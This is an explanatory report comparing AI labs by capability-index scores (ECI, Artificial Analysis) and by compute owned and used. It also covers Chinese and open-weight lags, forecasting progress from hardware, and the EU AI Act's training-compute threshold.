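Two models can have the same index score and be good at different things. Ho and colleagues found examples by comparing each model's benchmark scores with those their equation predicted. On SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude models did better than predicted. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated on code and Google DeepMind on images.

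The pattern seems fairly general. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly the same data in which two numbers per model explained most of the variation in scores. The first was close to the general index. The second was high for models that were strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics, and the analyst called it "Claudiness".

Epoch AI responds by publishing separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity alongside the general one. All use the same scale, so a model that scores 155 in general and 160 in mathematics does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160. Each separate index needs only two benchmarks, so it can be noisier than the general one, but the software engineering index is still the better guide to which lab is ahead at coding. A model specialised for one task may excel at it despite a low general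 score.

### Does the index have a real unit?

Even if the index ranks models correctly, the distances between their scores may mean little. A point on the index does not correspond to any physical quantity. Critics argue that the spacing comes from the curve the index's makers chose, and that the same test results could fit many other scales.

In the example with three models, A, B and C have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3, so they look evenly spaced. If we cube each capability, giving 1, 8 and 27, and change the curve so that it takes the cube root first, the predicted scores and the order of the models stay the same. But the step from B to C is now almost three times as large as the step from A to B. Only the assumption that every benchmark follows the same simple curve makes the first scale right rather than the second.

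Epoch AI accepts that an index value means nothing by itself. Its public scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch maintains that the scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, but that other things people care about need not rise in equal steps. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so the same five points could take a model from four minutes to eight or from four hours to eight.

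Ho and colleagues suggest using familiar models as reference points instead. On their scale, OpenAI's o1-mini was about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5. This makes the numbers easier to picture but doesn't answer the objection, because "halfway" depends on the same spacing.

A time horizon has a natural unit, but equal steps don't necessarily represent equal gains. To fit its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. They found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily for shorter and longer tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their model also predicted results that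 weren't used to fit it better than METR's did, which is a good reason to believe it.

The objection matters little for a ranking of labs, because stretching the scale doesn't change their order, but it is serious for claims about how much better one model is than another. For instance, the estimate that GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.5 was worth about 28 times as much training compute assumes that gaining a point on the index takes as much compute near the top as it did for the much weaker Llama models.

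### Models that outsiders can't test

Public tests cover the models a lab has chosen to offer. If a lab keeps a stronger model to itself, its scores understate what it can do, and a rival that releases everything may look better than it should. METR warns that its published results are not a complete record of the most capable models. It publishes time horizons only for public models, and it skips some releases because testing one usually takes at least a week or two.

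Labs can reduce the problem by giving outside evaluators access to unpublished information. In October 2026 METR used such access to examine how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement for much of the assessment.

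A lab can also publish its own scores for an unreleased model, but these may not be on the same scale as public scores. Anthropic has built a private version of Epoch AI's index that adds hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. According to *Epoch AI*, an outside summary of the method, few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. An outsider could use the private index to compare Claude models with each other, but not to place an unreleased Claude model on Epoch AI's public ranking.

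## How do labs rank by output compared with their hardware?

In November 2026, the public AI model with the highest score came from Anthropic, which owns almost none of the chips it uses. Google owned far more chips than any rival, and its best model came third. The labs' ranking by compute used is closer to their ranking by score, though with only five labs the match could be luck.

### Five labs side by side

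The scores below come from two capability indices. The first, from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Its current version, v5, launched on 27 October, and 60% of it relies on questions or answers that are not public (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The second, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), links many more benchmarks, but the full table that Epoch AI used dates from 1 September, so it leaves out the newest models.

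The hardware figures are Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025, in millions of H100 equivalents.

| Lab | Owned by the lab or its parent | Used by the lab | Artificial Analysis, November 2026 | ECI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | almost none | 1.74 | 62 (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro) |
| Google DeepMind | 4.98 | 1.58 | 61 (Gemini 4 Neon) | 157.1 (Gemini 3.7 Flash) |
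| Anthropic | almost none | 1.19 | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) |
| Meta | 2.31 | 1.00 | 44 (Muse Wonder) | 155.2 (Muse Spark 1.2) |
| SpaceXAI | at least 0.55 | 0.64 | at most 50 (Grok 4.7) | 156.2 (Grok 4.6) |

Some of the November scores have to be calculated. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra five points above GPT-6 Astra, which has 57 according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. That gives GPT-6.2 Astra a score of 62, which is consistent with Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) placing Neon third with 61.

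The limit for Grok 4.7 comes from the launch of v5, when OpenAI and Anthropic held the top five places and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. Artificial Analysis had a score for Grok 4.7 on one of the nine tests by the next day, so it had probably tested the model, and any overall score must have been 50 or lower. That makes SpaceXAI fourth or fifth. Meta's 44 is for the standard Muse Wonder. Meta introduced Muse Wonder Full at the same time, so its best model may be somewhat better than the table suggests.

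### Ownership against use

A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from 1 if they are identical to −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For five labs without ties,

rank correlation = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ 20

OpenAI used the most compute, followed by Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. Anthropic scored highest, followed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, if SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 scored below Meta's Muse Wonder. The rank correlation between compute and score is then 0.7. If Grok 4.7 scored above Muse Wonder, it is 0.6.

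Chip ownership is a much worse predictor of output rank. OpenAI and Anthropic tie for last place in ownership, so each gets a rank of 4.5. The ordinary correlation between the ownership and output ranks is −0.56, or −0.67 if Grok 4.7 was ahead of Muse Wonder.

This is the pattern one would expect if labs need compute but don't need to own it. With only five labs, though, the pattern could be due to chance. Of the 120 ways to order five labs, 14 (12%) have a correlation of 0.7 or more with the order of compute used, and 17.5% have a correlation of 0.6 or more. The correlation would have to reach 0.9 to meet the usual 5% standard for ruling out chance. The order of compute used is also uncertain, because there is about a 40% chance that DeepMind used more than OpenAI. If it did, both correlations fall by 0.1.

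The negative correlation for ownership comes from the two labs that rent their chips, and it doesn't mean that owning chips makes a lab's models worse. Among the three companies with large fleets of their own, Google has both the most chips and the best model.

Chip ownership looks like an even worse guide to capability when labs beyond these five are included. Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of AI chips, but its Nova Pro model, released in December 2024, scored only 123.9 on the ECI. DeepSeek's V3, released the same month, scored 133.1, and OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7.

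When the labs are ranked by compute used and by output, only Anthropic is clearly out of place. The other four are in the same order on both rankings, except perhaps Meta and SpaceXAI. Anthropic used an estimated 1.19 million H100 equivalents and Meta 1.00 million, and the ranges overlap enough that there is about a one-in-three chance Meta used more. Yet Anthropic's best model scored 65 and Meta's 44. Anthropic added a lot of compute in 2026, including all of Colossus 1 and, by Epoch AI's estimate, about 200,000 H100 equivalents at its Indiana campus in the first half of the year. That may explain part of the gap, but better methods and data probably explain more.

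### Other tests and other weeks

The September ECI gives almost the same result as Artificial Analysis. It ranks the labs in the order Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI, Meta, so its correlation is 0.6 with compute used and −0.67 with hardware owned. Both indices rank the same three labs above the other two.

Whether OpenAI or Anthropic ranks first depends on the work being tested. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives newer ECI scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. If the other three labs kept their places, the correlation with compute used would rise to 0.8. Astra also led in mathematics, but on Epoch AI's software engineering index it scored 164, against 167 for Fable 5.1. In late November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked the newer GPT-6.2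 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, but also found it weak at software engineering.

The weaker labs can also look strong on a single test. AA-Briefcase, which makes up 15% of the Artificial Analysis index, rates models on office work. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) lists ratings of 1659 for Muse Wonder, 1638 for Grok 4.7 and 1609 for Gemini 4 Carbon, which led the index as a whole. Three weeks later, Google's Neon reached 1700. Someone choosing a model for office work in October had good reason to ignore the overall ranking.

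Two indices can disagree about the same pair of models. In August, Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported that Grok 4.6 was practically level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the then-current version of the Artificial Analysis index. On the ECI, Grok 4.6 scored 156.2 and Sol 161.1, and their 90% intervals don't overlap.

Even a single company's index can rank models differently when its tests change. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon and GPT-6 Astra 53 points each. A month later, version 5 of the index gave Argon 50 and Astra 57, apparently because Artificial Analysis had replaced some of the tests. Scores from different versions therefore aren't directly comparable.

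Release dates also affect a lab's rank. Before Argon, Google had gone more than seven months without a new closed model above its smaller Flash class. Argon scored 23 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, its predecessor in the larger class, and brought Google back into the top three. On 28 October, Carbon took first place with 59, though only selected users had access initially. By 18 November Google was third, even though its model was better than the one that had led earlier.

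These changes greatly affect the correlation for ownership. On 28 October, when Google ranked first, Anthropic second and OpenAI third, it was 0.05 to 0.15. Three weeks later it was −0.56 to −0.67, though no company's chip total had changed in the data. The correlation for compute used was 0.6 to 0.7 on both dates. The ownership correlation rises and falls with Google's rank because Google is the only one of the top three labs that owns a large fleet of chips.

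### Earlier fleets and later models

The main objection to tables like this is that they compare models with the wrong hardware. Developers train a model months before they release it, and the experiments behind it start even earlier, so chips that arrive this month can't have contributed to a model already on sale.

GPT-6 Astra's training data run to the end of April 2026, and OpenAI released it on 3 September, so at least some of its training took place in those four months. Final runs usually last two to four months, so much of the work probably used the chips OpenAI had in the first half of 2026. Hardware from the end of 2025 is therefore a reasonable match for models released in November 2026, though a little early for their final runs.

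The totals depend heavily on the date. During 2025, the compute each lab used grew by a factor of between 3.1 (SpaceXAI) and 5.7 (Anthropic). OpenAI's grew 4.5-fold, so a six-month-old figure for OpenAI would typically have been about half the current one. In testimony that Epoch AI cites, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put the company's compute bill for 2026 at $50 billion, about three times the figure for 2025. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is two-fifths of all the compute Google owned at the end of 2025, though some of those chips may serve other companies.

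Epoch AI has also estimated hardware for the end of 2024, so an earlier fleet can be compared with later models. The last two columns show each lab's best ECI score among models released by the end of the year.

| Lab | Owned, end of 2024 | Used, end of 2024 | 90% interval for use | Best ECI, 2024 | Best ECI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1,360,000 | 420,000 | 214,000–775,000 | 135.2 | 153.1 |
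| OpenAI | almost none | 384,000 | 276,000–485,000 | 142.7 | 155.1 |
| Meta | 829,000 | 248,000 | 124,000–480,000 | 129.0 | 133.0 |
| Anthropic | almost none | 209,000 | 145,000–298,000 | 134.3 | 150.0 |
| SpaceXAI | about 167,000 | 203,000 | 171,000–237,000 | 130.8 | 146.9 |

The table below gives the rank correlations for several dates. The owners ranked in the same order at the end of both years, so the table has only one column for ownership.

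| Scores of the best models up to | Owned | Used, end of 2024 | Used, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 (ECI) | −0.31 | 0.6 | – |
| August 2025 (ECI) | −0.36 | 0.1 | – |
| December 2025 (ECI) | −0.31 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| August 2026 (ECI) | −0.67 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| November 2026 (Artificial Analysis) | −0.56 to −0.67 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.6 to 0.7 |

Ownership correlates negatively with scores in every row of the table, even allowing for a delay between the two. A delay doesn't clearly strengthen the correlation for compute used either. Compute at the end of 2024 has a correlation of 0.6 with scores a year later, and compute at the end of 2025 has a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7 with scores eleven months later. The highest correlation in the table, 0.9, is between compute and scores from the same month. That may be because the labs with the most compute at the end of 2025 had also been ahead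 for most of the year, or it may be chance, since picking the best of several correlations makes a lucky result more likely.

Compute figures seem to become less useful as they age. By August 2026, the compute ranking from the end of 2024 was almost useless as a guide to capability, mainly because Anthropic, which had been fourth in compute, was now first in capability. Its compute had also grown faster than any other lab's in 2025.

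The correlation was 0.1 in August 2025 for a different reason. xAI, the lab with the least compute, had moved up to second place on the ECI with the release of Grok 4 in July. But Grok 4 and the best models from Google and Anthropic scored within 2.5 points of each other, and their intervals overlapped. By December, Google and Anthropic had both released better models, and xAI was back in fourth place.

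The labs' ranking by compute at the end of 2024 is uncertain. Epoch AI calls its estimate of DeepMind's share of Google's chips that year "a fairly unprincipled guess". If the estimates are independent and roughly normal on a log scale, there is a 42% chance that OpenAI used more compute than DeepMind, and a 36% chance that Anthropic used more than Meta. If both were true, the correlation between compute and December 2025 scores would be 0.9 instead of 0.6. Under Epoch AI's median estimates, much of the mismatch between compute and capability comes from Meta, which ranked third in compute but last in capability. Its best ECI score rose by only four points in 2025, while every other lab's rose by at least 12.

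### Chinese labs

Chinese labs can't be included in the hardware comparison because Epoch AI's estimates of compute used don't cover them. Their scores would put them among the five American labs. On the September ECI, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3, just above the best models from Google, SpaceXAI and Meta. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max scored 156.4 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 155.2. The intervals for all these models overlap. In the later Artificial Analysis results, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, two points more than Muse Wonder.

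China's leading AI labs probably have much less money for chips than OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI reports that China's top six AI firms together earn about 10% as much AI revenue as those two companies combined, although Alibaba can also draw on its other businesses.

Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. Based on Epoch AI's mid-2026 figures for Colossus 2, that would be about 80,000 H100 equivalents, or more if Colossus 2 had grown by November.

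China doesn't necessarily have 7% of America's compute, because a national total is the sum of every site, and one country may have a few huge data centres while another has many smaller ones. Comparing single sites can also mislead about American labs. In September 2026, the only working campus in OpenAI's Stargate project was less powerful than Anthropic's campus in Indiana, yet at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 46% more compute in total than Anthropic. Horinger's capacity also doesn't show how many chips Moonshot or DeepSeek can use, since they may have none there and may rent chips elsewhere.

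People usually express the gap in output in months. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) calculated from Artificial Analysis scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with public weights, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

How large a difference in ability that delay represents depends on how fast the leaders are improving. Since September 2024, the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for the earlier models without extended reasoning. At the current rate, a three-month delay is a gap of 3.5 points, which would have been a seven-month delay at the older rate. A lab's delay can therefore halve while its gap in ability stays the same, because the leaders have sped up. Raschka used a different index, so the 3.5 points is only an illustration.

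The delay also depends heavily on release dates. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, only 34 days had passed since the first model with a higher ECI score, OpenAI's o1. Kimi K3's delay, in July 2026, was 133 days, counting from GPT-5.4 Pro. This increase isn't enough to show that Chinese labs are falling steadily further behind, because the delay grows each day until the next strong Chinese release and then drops.

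Gaps in points can be just as misleading. When Artificial Analysis moved to v5, the gap between the best model overall and the best open-weight model widened from 3 points to 12. The old gap may have been too small because developers of open models had trained for the public tests, which make up less of v5. Harder tests could also have spread the scores out.

Chinese labs make the best open models, but the gap between open and closed models differs from the gap between China and the United States. Raschka estimated that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the closed frontier, twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Some of Alibaba's strongest models are closed.

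The delay may also vary by skill. Epoch AI estimated on 16 October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, where Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. That is about twice Raschka's figure, but the two estimates use different indices and dates, and Moonshot had not yet released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Open models may well lag further in cybersecurity than in general, but these two estimates are not enough to establish that.

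A lab can trail the leaders by only a few months and still have much less hardware. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, matching a three-month-old result takes only about 1.6 times less compute than the original. For a result six or seven months old, the factor is about 2.6. If a lab's training compute trails the leaders' by more than that, it has to make up the rest with better methods or by learning from the leaders' models.

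## What can hardware totals forecast that test scores cannot?

Testers can only score a model that exists. Hardware is visible earlier, because a lab has to order chips and arrange power long before it can train a model with them, and many of the figures become public through contracts, testimony and documents for investors. The hardware limits how much compute the next model's training can use, how many copies of the model can run, and how many experiments its developers can run, although nobody can tell from these figures how good the model will be.

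### Orders and power contracts

By May 2026, Epoch AI could describe much of the hardware that leading labs expected to have in 2027. OpenAI forecast that its data centres would reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts that year, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, the company's power capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, a little slower than the threefold growth of 2024 and 2025. Outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. Because newer chips do more computing per watt, Epoch AI inferred from this that computing power would grow roughly fourfold for another year.

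Plans can slip, and companies have reasons to make them sound large. In the same month, SpaceX was aiming for about 1.4 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at Colossus 2. By the middle of the year the site had around 1.1 million.

Hardware figures can also help forecast a slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share was growing. In a simple case from Epoch AI, the two start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% in five. After that, they can hardly grow faster than the supply of chips. Keeping up fourfold growth would then require the industry to more than double its spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI were dramatically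 speeding up the whole economy. It doesn't expect progress to stop then, since chips would keep improving and labs could still train new models with the compute they had.

### A ceiling on the next training run

A lab's largest possible run is the one that uses all of its chips:

largest run = chips the lab can use × peak FLOP/s × MFU × seconds

OpenAI could use computing power equivalent to about 384,000 H100 chips at the end of 2024. At 40% utilization, that fleet could have done 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, or an eighteenth of that. The same calculation for xAI's 203,000 H100 equivalents gives 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5 × 10^26.

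The comparison is rough, because both fleets were growing and the Grok 4 figure includes Grok 3's pre-training. Even so, the ceiling would have predicted the size of Grok 4's training fairly well and GPT-5's very poorly. GPT-5 also scored higher on the index. A ceiling is most useful for ruling out claims, such as that GPT-4.5 took 4 × 10^27 FLOP.

### How many copies can run at once

Once a lab has a good model, its fleet determines how much work the model can do:

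copies = chips used for inference × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per copy

A "copy" here is one conversation or one agent at work, and many copies can share a chip. In SemiAnalysis's tests of DeepSeek's R1, a GB200 produced 4,728 tokens per second when each user received 100, which is enough for 47 copies. A fleet of 100,000 GB200s could therefore run about 4.7 million copies. A fleet of 250,000 H100s has almost the same total in H100e but could run only about 370,000 copies, because the two chips differ far more in inference speed than in peak speed. Forecasting the number of copies therefore requires knowing the types of chip as well as the total.

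Labs increasingly use these copies for their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had done less work than the humans. OpenAI updated the figures in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. By October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents averaged 5.7 workdays a day per researcher, and more than two-thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents at once.

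The median researcher's use of coding agents, valued at OpenAI's list prices, rose from just over $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 in October. That fits the estimate in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. A fleet of chips that grows fourfold a year doubles only every six months. If the number of chips needed grew as fast as the value of the tokens, the agents' share of the fleet would rise tenfold every four months. The number of chips would then soon limit the trend, unless running each agent took much less computing.

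More agents don't necessarily produce more research. OpenAI's success rate on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, though researchers were also choosing different tasks to delegate. Some interviewees criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". But in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

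### How many experiments researchers can try

In August 2026, OpenAI ran more experiments per active experimenter than at any time since it began tracking the figure in January 2025. OpenAI notes that agent use and available compute had both grown, so the increase doesn't show which mattered more. The company expects compute to become a more important limit as agents remove other limits.

A lab can quickly find other uses for its chips. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted its Astra models to more secure research systems after early signs that they might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the GPUs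 and that the total fell by only about 2%. An outsider who knew the size of OpenAI's fleet could have predicted the total amount of research computing quite well, but not which models it was used for.

In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers imagined having much more capable AI to help with their work. Most named the time it takes to run experiments as the main constraint on going faster.

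How tight that constraint is depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists often describe such trade-offs with a formula in which ρ measures how easily one input replaces the other:

pace = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Labour (including work by AI) and compute both equal 1 today. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers ρ = −0.2 and finds that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up progress only about 30-fold. As labour grows, labour^ρ shrinks to zero, which leaves (½)^(−5), or 32. At ρ = −1 the limit would be a factor of two, and at ρ = 0 there would be no limit. Whenever there is a limit, doubling compute doubles it. In those cases a fleet total would be a good forecast of the fastest pace a lab could reach, but Epoch AI, in a passage the essay quotes, says it knows of no good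 estimate of ρ.

Many past methods needed little hardware to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used in the experiments that introduced each one. Nine took negligible compute, though some of these needed many chips for a short time. About half of the 36 could have been developed on eight H100s. The experiments for the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could do in little more than a day.

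However, among methods that took a significant amount of compute, the FLOP required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the typical new method in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s. OpenAI already has more than a thousand times as much compute, so the size of its fleet would limit how many such projects it could run at once but would hardly affect whether it could attempt one.

Barnett concludes that capping compute alone would not dramatically slow the discovery of new methods. But the study counts only the experiments in the original papers, leaving out failed attempts, much of the later testing at larger scale, and everything that closed labs did not publish. Those omissions are probably large, since final runs use only a small part of a leading lab's research compute.

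### Extrapolating compute or extrapolating scores

A forecaster can extrapolate growth in a lab's compute or in the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the best ECI score went from rising about 6 points a year to about 14 when the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI fitted one line to the earlier models and another to the reasoning models. The table extends the earlier line at the same rate after February 2025.

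| | 12 September 2024 | 3 September 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier models' line | 132.6 | 145.2 | 147.3 |
| Reasoning models' line | 137.3 | 165.3 | 170.0 |
| Best model released that day | 136.6 (o1-mini) | 166 (GPT-6 Astra) | – |

Epoch AI's line for reasoning models, fitted to models released up to June 2026, was within a point of GPT-6 Astra's score, which Lee reports from a slightly later version of the index. The older line would have been about 21 points too low. Extrapolating scores works until the rate changes, and the scores don't show a change until models that break the old pattern have come out. The first reasoning model in the table was still within the older line's 90% range, but OpenAI's o1, three months later, was well above it.

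OpenAI's own chip fleet would not have given an earlier warning that the index was about to speed up, because the fleet grew at about the same rate in both years. Nvidia's AI sales are a better candidate, since they more than quadrupled in 2023, a year before the index sped up. But labs also had those chips for their other models, which stayed close to the old trend line until February 2025. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model of the period, was only two points above that line. The change came mainly from a new way of training that needed little compute at first. More chips may have helped researchers discover it, but an outsider could not have predicted the discovery from chip sales.

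The date of the change is less certain than the table suggests. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI used a computer to estimate the date and got 8 April 2024, with the pace rising from about 8 to 15 points a year. The 90% interval for the date ended in August, before any reasoning model was out. The early date may be a result of the method, which required the two lines to meet. The newer lines are nearly five points apart in September 2024, and a continuous line can only account for such a jump by steepening earlier. The same method put a speed-up in METR's time horizons in October 2024, which fits the reasoning models better.

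Each forecast depends on different things staying the same. To predict scores from compute, a forecaster has to assume that chips arrive on time, that labs keep using a similar share of them for training, and that a given increase in compute keeps having the same effect. In Ho and colleagues' comparison of Llama models, ten times as much training compute added about nine points on the ECI's current scale. If training compute grew fourfold each year, it would then add between five and six points a year. That is less than half of the recent pace, and the rest would have to come from better methods.

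Extending the trend in scores avoids these steps, but assumes that compute and methods together will keep adding 14 points a year. The trend would not show a coming shortage of chips. If compute growth slowed from fourfold to threefold a year, the direct loss would be only about one point a year by the Llama estimate. The loss from running fewer experiments could be larger.

A second speed-up may already have begun. METR examined Anthropic between August and October 2026 and estimated that its models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up.

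Growth in research compute may explain much of this speed-up, as Tadepalli argues. If so, an outsider could have predicted it from Anthropic's fast-growing chip fleet, though not from the size of the training runs. One company's record isn't enough to settle the question.

### Why some laws count training compute

A regulator may want to know which models need attention before anyone has tested them. Training compute can help because a developer can calculate it before the run starts. At the reported speed, Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B would have taken about 66 days and passed 10^25 FLOP after about 17. A regulator who relied on test scores would have had to wait for a model good enough to test, and would then have faced the problems of leaked questions and unsuitable test setups. Kinniment and colleagues say that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder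 to measure.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against attack. The developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will.

The main objection is that a fixed threshold goes out of date as methods improve. The training figures below are Epoch AI's estimates, and the scores come from the September 2026 ECI.

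| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | yes | 126.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 7.8 × 10^24 | no | 129.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | no | 139.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | yes | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | no | 146.1 |

Kimi K2 Thinking is below the threshold, although it scores 20 points higher than GPT-4, which is probably above it. Barnett uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP in 2026 achieves what took 9 × 10^25 in 2024. Lowering the threshold would cover more of the efficient models, but also more weak ones. A threshold low enough to include R1 would also include Qwen2.5-72B, which used almost twice as much compute as R1 and scored ten points lower.

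Gundlach and colleagues found that new methods help very small training runs less, which would make those runs less of a worry. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023, but at small scales Gundlach's team could account for less than a hundredfold gain. This is little reassurance about models like R1, whose training compute was only a factor of two and a half below the threshold.

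Defenders of the threshold reply that it is only a first filter, and the AI Act treats it that way. A developer above the line can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the line on grounds such as its abilities or its number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold as methods and hardware improve. These provisions answer much of the objection, but only if regulators use them. Regulators will need test results to find the next efficient model below 10^25 FLOP.
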